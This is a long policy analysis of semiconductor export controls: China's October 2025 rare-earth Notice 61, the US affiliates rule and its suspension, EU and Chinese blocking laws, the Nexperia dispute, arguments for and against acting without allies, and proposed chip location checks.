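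Operators also have to guess how firmly Washington will apply the rule. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and says a middle course is more likely. An operator with profitable Chinese tenants might gamble that Washington will soften the rule before the 17 February deadline. If it does not need new Nvidia chips for a few years, the threat of losing them will do little to deter it. BIS would then need the host government's help to find out what the operator was doing, and Malaysia's government has already refused to exclude Chinese companies.

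## China's direct product rule and foreign blocking laws

Since 2020 China has issued several rules that punish companies for obeying foreign restrictions. In October 2025 its Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) also claimed authority over goods that foreign factories make with Chinese materials or technology. The European Union has had a law against obeying certain American sanctions since 1996.

### The rare-earth rule of October 2025

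Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, keep magnets strong at high temperatures, which matters in electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. It had required licences to export seven rare earths since April 2025, and on 9 October it extended its control to foreign-made goods through MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). Under the notice, a foreign company needed a Chinese permit to send three kinds of goods to any place outside mainland China:

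- foreign-made magnets, parts containing them, and sputtering targets (the material from which chip factories deposit thin films), if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value
- listed goods made abroad using technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths or for making magnets
- listed goods that came from China in the first place

The value threshold was very low. A Japanese company selling a $10,000 precision motor would have needed a permit if the motor contained $10 worth of Chinese dysprosium. Under the usual American de minimis rule, the same motor could contain up to $2,500 worth of controlled American parts without a permit. Each seller also had to declare the item's Chinese rare-earth content to the next buyer, so a motor maker would have had to find out what was in the magnets it bought.

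Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translates the technology clause as covering only goods that contain Chinese rare earths. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs reads it as covering goods made with Chinese technology, wherever the metal came from. Under the firm's reading, an Australian refinery that processed Australian ore with Chinese know-how would need a permit, just as a foreign chip factory can need an American licence because it uses American tools. The firm's reading seems more likely, because MOFCOM restricted exports of the same technologies that day.

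MOFCOM would in principle refuse permits for foreign military users and for anything that might improve military capabilities. It would decide case by case on goods for AI research with potential military uses, and on goods for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or less, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the equipment and materials used to produce them. TSMC and ASML could therefore have kept their supplies, but only if Chinese officials kept approving the permits.

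| | American rules | China's Notice 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Content threshold | Over 25% for most destinations, over 10% for a few, zero for some goods | 0.1% |
| Production test | American technology or software, or equipment derived from them | Rare-earth technology; no separate test for equipment |
| Goods | From AI chips to almost anything, depending on the version | 13 rare-earth metals, alloys and oxides, and certain magnets and targets |
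| Destinations | Set by each version | Everywhere outside mainland China |
| Seller's knowledge | Often required | No such condition |
| Exempt partner countries | In the Russia and chipmaking-equipment rules | None |

The newsletter Geopolitechs compared the Chinese clauses with the corresponding American ones and found them closely similar in scope. China had already claimed some authority over resales abroad. According to the law firm GvW (2025), a December 2024 notice restricted reexports of certain Chinese goods to the United States. But the law firm Jones Day (2025) considers Notice 61 the first detailed account of how MOFCOM would apply its general power over foreign-made goods.

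China suspended the clauses on foreign-made goods before they were due to start on 1 December 2025. No foreign manufacturer had to apply for a permit under them, so there is no evidence of whether MOFCOM could have traced $10 worth of dysprosium through a Japanese supply chain.

### The American rule on affiliates

Ten days before China's announcement, BIS had greatly expanded the reach of its Entity List. Until then, a listing covered a company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, as DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) explains. A listed company could set up a new subsidiary and keep buying through it until BIS listed the subsidiary too.

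BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* automatically applied the same restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed entities. According to the Federal Register, BIS counted indirect ownership and added together the stakes of several listed owners. If one listed company held 30% of a factory and another held 20%, the factory was restricted. If a listed company owned half of a holding company that owned half of a factory, the factory was also restricted, even though the listed company's effective share was only 25%.

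The rule, usually called the affiliates rule, closed a gap, but sellers had to investigate the ownership of every customer because BIS did not publish the names of the affiliates. It also extended the special direct product rules to affiliates of companies whose Entity List entries carry footnotes, such as Huawei. China's Notice 61 used the same 50% test for subsidiaries of buyers on its own control lists.

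### Two suspensions and their extension

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China suspended Notice 61 and five other notices from that October, and BIS suspended the affiliates rule. Both suspensions were for a year. The law firm Paul, Weiss pointed out that the American requirements would return automatically when the year ended unless BIS acted.

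Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 23 September 2026 that the US-China trade truce would continue until 10 January (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). Both governments put the extension into effect on 9 November. BIS issued its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), and MOFCOM issued a short statement (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Neither the expanded American end-user controls nor the new Chinese rare earth controls came back into force.

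| Measure | Suspended since | First end date | End date as of 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American affiliates rule | 10 November 2025 | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Notice 61 and five related Chinese notices | 7 November 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's near-ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | November 2025 | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

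China did not suspend its April 2025 licensing requirement for seven rare earths, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that China still bans dual-use exports to the American military.

The truce also held after BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing. On 17 November MOFCOM threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But a week later MOFCOM extended the suspension of its export controls on gallium and the other metals, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). China's threat over rare earths had helped it obtain the suspension of one American export control but did not prevent BIS from adding another.

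### Europe's blocking statute

A blocking statute forbids companies to obey specified foreign laws. Britain used one against the pipeline sanctions in 1982. The European Union adopted its own in 1996, after Congress passed laws that penalised foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The EU statute bars European companies from complying with the American laws listed in its annex, and bars European courts from enforcing American judgments based on them. A company that loses money because of those laws can sue to recover it. The European Commission can let a company comply if not complying would seriously harm the company or the EU.

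The EU's blocking statute had some success as a bargaining tool. In 1998 the EU and the United States reached a settlement over the Cuban sanctions, and American presidents kept the most contentious part suspended until 2019. The statute did much less to change how companies behaved. In 2018 the EU extended it to cover the Iran sanctions that President Trump was restoring, but Total, Siemens and Maersk pulled back from Iran anyway. Germany's maximum fine for breaking the statute was €500,000, which was trivial compared with losing access to American banks or customers.

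Companies can also end a contract without giving a reason. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States, cut off an Iranian bank's telephone and internet services. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company that ends a contract this way must prove it was not obeying American sanctions if the evidence suggests that it was. But a national court must also consider whether forcing the company to keep the contract would cause it disproportionate losses.

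The EU does not appear to have added American chip controls to the annex of its blocking statute. If it did, ASML could be fined in Europe for refusing an order from a Chinese customer, but could lose access to its American light sources if it accepted the order.

The anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, puts the burden of responding on governments instead of companies. It applies when a foreign country restricts trade or investment, or threatens to do so, to make the EU or one of its members adopt or drop a policy. The Commission investigates, the member states decide by qualified majority whether there is coercion, and the EU tries to negotiate. If that fails, it can impose tariffs, restrict exports or exclude foreign companies from public contracts. The MATCH Act could fit this definition because it would restrict allied companies' sales unless their governments changed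 their laws. According to People's Daily Online, the Dutch prime minister has called the act "extra-jurisdictional". The EU does not appear to have used the instrument against any country by early December 2026.

### China's blocking rules and their first uses

China created a list of "unreliable" foreign companies in 2020 and adopted blocking rules and an anti-sanctions law in 2021. It issued detailed regulations for applying the law in March 2025 and added Decrees 834 and 835 in spring 2026. Decree 834 protects Chinese supply chains from foreign interference. Decree 835 lets the government forbid anyone from carrying out foreign measures that it considers unlawful claims of jurisdiction. According to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026), Decree 835 also allows surprise inspections and creates a "Malicious Entity List" of foreigners who promote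 such measures.

MOFCOM issued its first order under the 2021 blocking rules on 2 May 2026, forbidding compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of buying Iranian oil. The order applies to Chinese companies and to foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). Companies can apply for an exemption if obeying the order would cause exceptional hardship (Fortune, 2026). China then used Decree 835 in May against European investigations of Nuctech, which makes security scanners, and in August against those of the retailer JD.com, according to Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026).

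Chinese companies can also sue anyone who harms them by carrying out foreign sanctions. In early 2026 Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company, sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks for about $40 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The banks had stopped Haiyue's payments to a Hong Kong company that the US Treasury later sanctioned. Both cases were still pending when the firm wrote.

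China has not issued a blocking order against American chip controls, as far as published records show. MOFCOM came closest with its May 2025 warning over BIS's guidance on Huawei's chips. MOFCOM put TechInsights, the company that had found TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors, on its unreliable entity list on the day of Notice 61. The package of countermeasures China announced in August 2026 concerned American restrictions on telecoms, drones and other equipment, and sanctions related to Xinjiang, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026).

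This restraint makes sense because a blocking order works best against companies inside China. MOFCOM can order a bank in Shanghai to keep serving a refinery, but it cannot make a factory in Taiwan produce a chip. Chinese companies also still want foreign chips and equipment, which could become harder to get if China punished the suppliers.

### A company caught between two laws

Suppose MOFCOM did issue an order against the November 2026 rule. A Singaporean company with a sales subsidiary in Shanghai rents 1,000 H100s in Johor to a Chinese customer for $2 an hour each. The remaining two years of the contract are worth about $35 million. The chips provide 15.8 million TPP, above the American limit of 12 million, and BIS refuses a licence.

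If the company keeps the contract, BIS can cut it off from new Nvidia chips. If it cancels, the customer can sue in China, where the Shanghai subsidiary's assets would be at risk. The company could instead remove 242 chips to bring the data centre just under the American limit. Only about $8.5 million of the contract would then be in dispute, but the customer could still argue that the company was obeying American law.

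The company might try to protect the subsidiary by having its head office in Singapore make the decision. The 2021 blocking rules apply mainly to people and companies in China. Debevoise thinks Decree 835 arguably reaches further, although it is unclear what a foreign company outside China would have to do. The company's choice would probably depend on whether it needed new American chips more than its Chinese business.

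The nearest real case is Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and electronics. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the affiliates rule brought Nexperia under the same restrictions on 29 September 2025. The next day the Dutch economics minister used a 1952 law to gain the power to block company decisions, citing alleged improper transfers of production capacity to a foreign company that Nexperia's chief executive owned. Dutch court documents later showed that American officials had said in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace the chief executive to be exempt from the restrictions.

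On 4 October MOFCOM banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package most of its chips. Three days later a Dutch court suspended Nexperia's chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator. The minister suspended the Dutch order in November, but the court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation of Nexperia.

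Nexperia's position differed from the hypothetical Singaporean company's because neither government ordered it to disobey the other's law. The Dutch measures applied to a company in the Netherlands and the Chinese ban applied to factories in China, so each government could enforce its decision on its own territory. This divided the company, because its European factories needed Chinese packaging plants that its Dutch management no longer controlled. Wingtech's lawsuit is closer to the hypothetical case. In May 2026, Wingtech sued Nexperia and its executives in China for about $1.2 billion, arguing that they had carried out discriminatory Dutch measures.

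### Whether American practice invited imitation

Critics of the direct product rule had long warned that other countries would copy it. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, Notice 61 was China's first use of tools that the United States had largely used to control chip exports. MOFCOM defended such controls as "internationally common practice" in answers published by the metals news service SMM. Notice 61's 50% ownership test and its timing, ten days after the affiliates rule, also suggest that it was a response to Washington.

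But China had used its trade leverage long before BIS wrote the Huawei rule. Rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped for weeks in 2010 during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. In 2021, after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name, China pressed European manufacturers to remove Lithuanian parts from goods they sold in China. A 2017 draft of China's export control law included a content rule for foreign-made goods, three years before the Huawei rule. MOFCOM had probably prepared much of Notice 61 before the affiliates rule appeared, since six technical notices would be hard to draft in ten days.

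The American example therefore explains the form of Notice 61 better than it explains China's decision to use its rare earths as leverage. The April 2025 licence requirements had already forced some foreign car factories to stop production, even though they made no claim over foreign-made goods. MOFCOM could also have controlled resale by refusing metal to any magnet maker that would not promise to avoid certain customers.

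American precedent made China's notice harder to oppose on principle. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called the notice a "global supply-chain power grab" in October 2025. European governments had been making much the same complaint about American export law since 1982.

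## Arguments for and against acting without allies

A government that wants to keep a technology from a rival can write a rule that foreign companies must obey, or it can persuade other governments to write their own. Political scientists have studied this choice since the Cold War, mostly through economic sanctions. Applying their findings to chips requires some care, because sanctions are usually meant to change a government's behaviour, while export controls are meant to deny it a product.

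### Control of a step that nobody can replace

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Farrell and Newman gave the best-known explanation of why a powerful state may not need other governments' consent. Networks for payments, data and production tend to run through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon" effect) or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint" effect).

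The theory applies only when a state has jurisdiction over a hub with no good substitute, and has the laws and officials to use that jurisdiction. Several steps in chip production have no good substitute, but ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese, so the United States needs the direct product rule to claim jurisdiction over what they make.

Lind and Mastanduno (2025) object in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that chokepoints work best in the short term, before the target has adapted. A supporter can reply that a temporary lead is still worth having, especially where a substitute would take a decade to build. But Lind and Mastanduno also expect governments to extend controls well past the original chokepoint, to goods that other countries can supply. Farrell and Newman's theory gives no reason to expect controls on those goods to succeed.

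### Companies that obey while their governments protest

A second argument for acting alone is that companies care more about their own losses than about their governments' opinions. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000) gives the example of a 1996 American law that threatened foreign companies investing in Iranian energy. The European Union and Japan protested, but the law still helped keep most foreign capital out of Iran.

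The threat of American penalties did not stop every foreign company. In 1997 the French company Total arranged to sell its North American refining business and then signed a $2 billion gas contract with Iran. Washington waived the penalties in 1998 to settle its dispute with the EU. The threat was weaker against Total because it had less to lose in America, and the French government's support helped it avoid punishment.

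Drezner also found statistical support for acting alone. In 110 sanctions cases, informal coalitions won fewer concessions than a country acting by itself. Coalition members tended to drift away, so the target had reason to wait. Coalitions backed by an international organisation did better than either.

For chip controls, however, his figures on economic damage are more relevant than those on concessions. Sanctions cost the target an average of 1.0% of its national income when the leading country acted alone and 3.6% when cooperation was significant. A coalition may be better at keeping goods from the target even if it is bad at extracting a political concession.

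### Speed and stockpiles

A government that acts alone can impose an export control overnight. Negotiations with allies take months, and a target that hears of them can use the time to buy the goods before the control takes effect.

The stockpiling of chipmaking equipment after October 2022 does not really support this argument, because the United States created the opportunity for it by acting before its allies. Lind and Mastanduno describe Chinese companies buying lithography machines and chemicals after Washington announced its controls and before its partners announced theirs. A direct product rule for equipment could have closed this gap by binding Dutch and Japanese suppliers on the same day, but it would have caused an immediate quarrel with both governments.

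CoCom, the Cold War control group, avoided the problem because its decisions applied to all members at once. But it needed unanimity, so one reluctant member could cause a long delay. Speed is therefore a reason to act alone mainly when the United States controls the whole supply or is prepared to impose its rule on allied companies immediately.

### Paying first to bring others in

Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, defends acting alone first on different grounds, as a way to get other countries to cooperate. Those countries would rather let the leading country bear the burden, so it uses threats or side payments, such as aid, to bring them in. These work only if the others believe the leader will follow through. A leader that has already given up its own sales is more believable, because backing down would embarrass it. In 99 sanctions cases since 1945, Martin found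 that costlier measures coincided with more cooperation.

That doesn't prove that the costs brought the others in. A grave crisis could make the leader accept heavy losses and also alarm its allies. Martin's estimates are also imprecise, because in every situation she tabulated, the plausible range for the number of participating countries extends down to one. She found that support from an international institution also makes a commitment more credible, which is an argument for working with others from the start.

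The Soviet pipeline dispute, one of four detailed cases in Martin's *Coercive cooperation*, fits her theory fairly well. American companies lobbied for weaker sanctions in 1982, and members of Congress introduced bills to end them, so European governments had good reason to doubt that Washington would escalate. Continued American grain sales probably added to that doubt, and Nvidia's licensed sales to China raise the same doubt today.

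The 2022 equipment controls are better evidence for Martin's argument. American toolmakers lost sales first, and Japan and the Netherlands then adopted their own controls. But a former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress", so the possibility that the United States would apply its own rules to Dutch machines may have mattered more than American toolmakers' lost sales.

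### What only the local government can do

Opponents of acting alone point first to enforcement, since BIS depends on local officials for searches, seizures and prosecutions abroad. According to Lind and Mastanduno, American officials told the Washington think tank CSIS that Chinese and Russian buyers can set up a shell company in days, while exposing one can take years. Police with access to the local company register and bank records could at least expose these companies sooner.

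But a government with the legal power to enforce export controls may not use it vigorously. In the 1980s investigators discovered that Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg had helped supply the Soviet Union with machines for making quieter submarine propellers. Both countries belonged to CoCom and already controlled such exports. Bown (2023) notes that Japanese courts gave Toshiba only a light penalty. Japan later toughened its export law, but only under heavy American pressure.

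Allied officials can also withhold information from a government that has coerced them. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* attributes Washington's influence over its Cold War allies partly to their trust in its security guarantees. CoCom kept working for more than a decade after the pipeline dispute, which is a reason not to exaggerate the danger, but Lind and Mastanduno think a similar dispute would do more harm now. CoCom members did at most 10% of their trade with the Soviet bloc, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Netherlands and Germany also face no direct military threat from China.

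Nobody has measured how much help allies have withheld over chips. This would be very hard to measure because, for example, an official in The Hague who decides not to pass on a suspicion about a customer leaves no public record.

### Removing American technology

Companies can escape a rule based on American inputs by no longer using them. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a four-part series of papers, calls this "designing out" American technology. "Designing around" it means inventing something that makes the restricted technology unnecessary.

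Critics of acting without allies usually cite commercial satellites, which Congress put under the stricter American arms-export rules from 1999. A European manufacturer responded by selling satellites without controlled American parts. Lind and Mastanduno report that American companies' share of the world market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005. European competitors were improving anyway, so the controls may not explain the whole fall.

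For chips, the clearest figure concerns design software. Three suppliers run from the United States held about 90% of the Chinese market around 2019 and nearly 70% in 2025, according to a CSIS paper reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025). This decline measures Chinese customers replacing American suppliers. The greater danger to the direct product rule is that Dutch, Japanese or Korean companies will remove American parts from products they sell to China, but no comparable figure for those companies appears to have been published by early December 2026.

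The closest evidence is CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of 31 American exporters in early 2026. Some respondents said customers were looking for suppliers not subject to American licensing, and 20% said they were restructuring their business to avoid certain controlled categories.

A CSIS paper on chipmaking equipment argues that broad, unilateral American controls greatly accelerated China's efforts to replace American tools. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, also from CSIS, counters that China had set out to end its dependence on foreign equipment long before the controls expanded.

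Allied participation would help with only part of this problem. If the Netherlands had the same controls as the United States, a Dutch toolmaker would gain nothing in China by removing American parts, because Dutch law would still block the sale. But allied controls would give Chinese chipmakers even more reason to buy Chinese tools, since they could no longer buy Dutch or Japanese ones.

### What American suppliers lost

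*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is the most careful study of the cost to American companies. It compares American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had added to its restricted lists with similar exporters to China whose customers were not listed. Its share-price analysis covers 156 suppliers and 250 additions to the lists between 2010 and 2022.

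- Affected suppliers' shares fell by 2.5% more than general market movements would predict. The average loss was $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion in all.
- The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and formed 60–68% fewer new relationships with Chinese companies.
- Over the next three years they did not make up the loss with new customers in the United States or in allied countries.
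- Foreign companies that supplied the listed customers and were not bound by the American controls saw their revenue rise.

The $130 billion estimate measures what the controls cost shareholders, not the cost of acting alone. An American company loses its Chinese customer whether or not Japan adopts the same rule. Allied participation mainly affects whether a Japanese company gets the order instead, so the last finding is the relevant one for allies.

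Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues, however, found no evidence of the effect they had expected in broader trade data. They matched controlled products to American export records for 2017 to 2021 and compared sales to China with sales elsewhere. Their data end before the chip controls of October 2022, and a serious loss for 156 companies can be hard to see in national trade figures.

The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, asked directly about lost sales in two surveys. *Member Survey 2026* (Sullivan, 2026) covered the council's members in general, and *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) focused on licensing.

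| | CSIS | Sullivan | Zheng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 31 | 175, of which 72 on the effects of controls | 31 |
| Cause of the losses | Licensing delays | Export controls and sanctions | Licensing delays |
| Lost sales to Chinese competitors | No separate figure | 61% | 73% |
| Lost sales to other foreign competitors | About half lost customers to foreign competitors of any kind | 47% | 55% |
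| Foreign alternatives | 88% have competitors with comparable products | No figure | 82% have pending licences for goods with comparable alternatives |

These measurements are weak because companies with complaints were more likely to answer, and all had an interest in looser controls. Zheng's percentages in the table are all multiples of one-eleventh, so they may come from as few as 11 companies. BIS could also fix part of the delay without any ally. CSIS's respondents said that most allied governments decide on licences within 60 days, while more than half reported average American reviews of over 180 days.

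Sullivan also cites a fall of more than 34% in China's direct imports of American chipmaking equipment in 2025, while Japanese and Dutch suppliers gained. But imports rose sharply from Singapore and Malaysia, where Applied Materials and Lam have factories. Some of the apparent loss was probably American companies supplying China from those factories instead.

### A new control group

Several writers have proposed a small successor to CoCom whose members could agree on controls for chips and chipmaking equipment without Russia's consent. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein called their version "CoCom's daughter" and pointed to the coalition against Russia as evidence that it could work. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* also calls for a new CoCom with effective enforcement.

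A group like this could announce controls in every member country on the same day, so buyers could not stockpile from partners that acted later. It would also give members some assurance that their competitors faced the same rules. Drezner found that coalitions without a formal organisation tended to break up, which supports creating one rather than relying on a loose understanding like that of January 2023.

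Lind and Mastanduno advise against a formal group because it would force governments to choose openly between Washington and Beijing. South Korea, for example, might refuse to join, and the United States would then be tempted to coerce it, which the group was supposed to prevent. Wolf and Weinstein would also let the group act on human rights and economic security, but Lind and Mastanduno expect each added purpose to make agreement harder. Taiwan's membership would be another difficulty. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, but a chip control group would make little sense without it.

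CoCom's history suggests that members need more than a shared list to cooperate, a subject Mastanduno studied in *Economic Containment*. The United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in economic and military aid in 1949, and it had less to offer as that aid declined after 1955. It also sometimes asked for exceptions to suit its foreign policy, which made it harder to refuse other members' requests. A new group would face the same problem if the United States kept licensing its own chip companies to sell to China.

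### Exemption in return for matching law

Under a less ambitious arrangement, the American rule applies to a country's companies until their government adopts an equivalent one. BIS used this arrangement in its Russia and chipmaking-equipment rules, and the MATCH Act would make it compulsory. In Martin's terms, the arrangement combines a threat with a side payment. It also leaves enforcement to officials who can inspect and prosecute.

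The offer of an exemption works only if the partner government values it more than the sales its companies would lose, and South Korea and Malaysia apparently did not in 2024. The government must also have the legal power to match the control. *U.S. Allies' Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) examines this question. According to Lind and Mastanduno, no American partner has anything like the direct product rule. An exemption must therefore be limited to shipments from the partner's own territory, as in BIS's 2024 equipment rule. Otherwise a Dutch machine resold from a third country could fall outside both Dutch and American law.

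Someone also has to decide whether a partner's export controls are equivalent to American ones. If BIS decides alone and can withdraw the exemption at any time, a partner may feel that it is administering American policy. A joint panel with published criteria would be fairer, but the United States would have to accept that the panel could rule against it, for example on whether the Dutch control list is equivalent.

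### Location checks built into chips

Some American lawmakers hope that technology can do part of the local inspectors' work. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to include a way to verify their location.

1. A secure server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result, which identifies that particular chip.
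3. The server times the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so half the round-trip time multiplied by 200 gives the greatest possible distance.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Johor. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server and cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so faking the result would mean copying the secret key.

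Chip location verification could have settled much of the dispute over Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips without anyone visiting a warehouse. It also needs little help from other governments, because American companies design most of the chips. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. But a voluntary system would miss the buyers who matter most, and older chips may not have a secure enough key.

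A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not respond to a location check. BIS could then refuse the owner more chips, but it would still need local officials to find out whether the chip was broken, in storage or in China. The timing used to locate a chip would also have to be much more precise in a place like Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. Foreign buyers may also suspect that a chip which reports its location can do other things for Washington. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. If allied customers came to share that suspicion, location checks would give them another reason to look for chips without American technology.

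A location check also cannot identify who is renting the chip. Washington could seek that information from the American companies that run data centres abroad, since it has authority over them wherever they operate. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, suggests that this authority may be Washington's second most far-reaching means of influencing AI abroad, after export controls. But Washington would probably have to negotiate any use of it with the countries that host the data centres.
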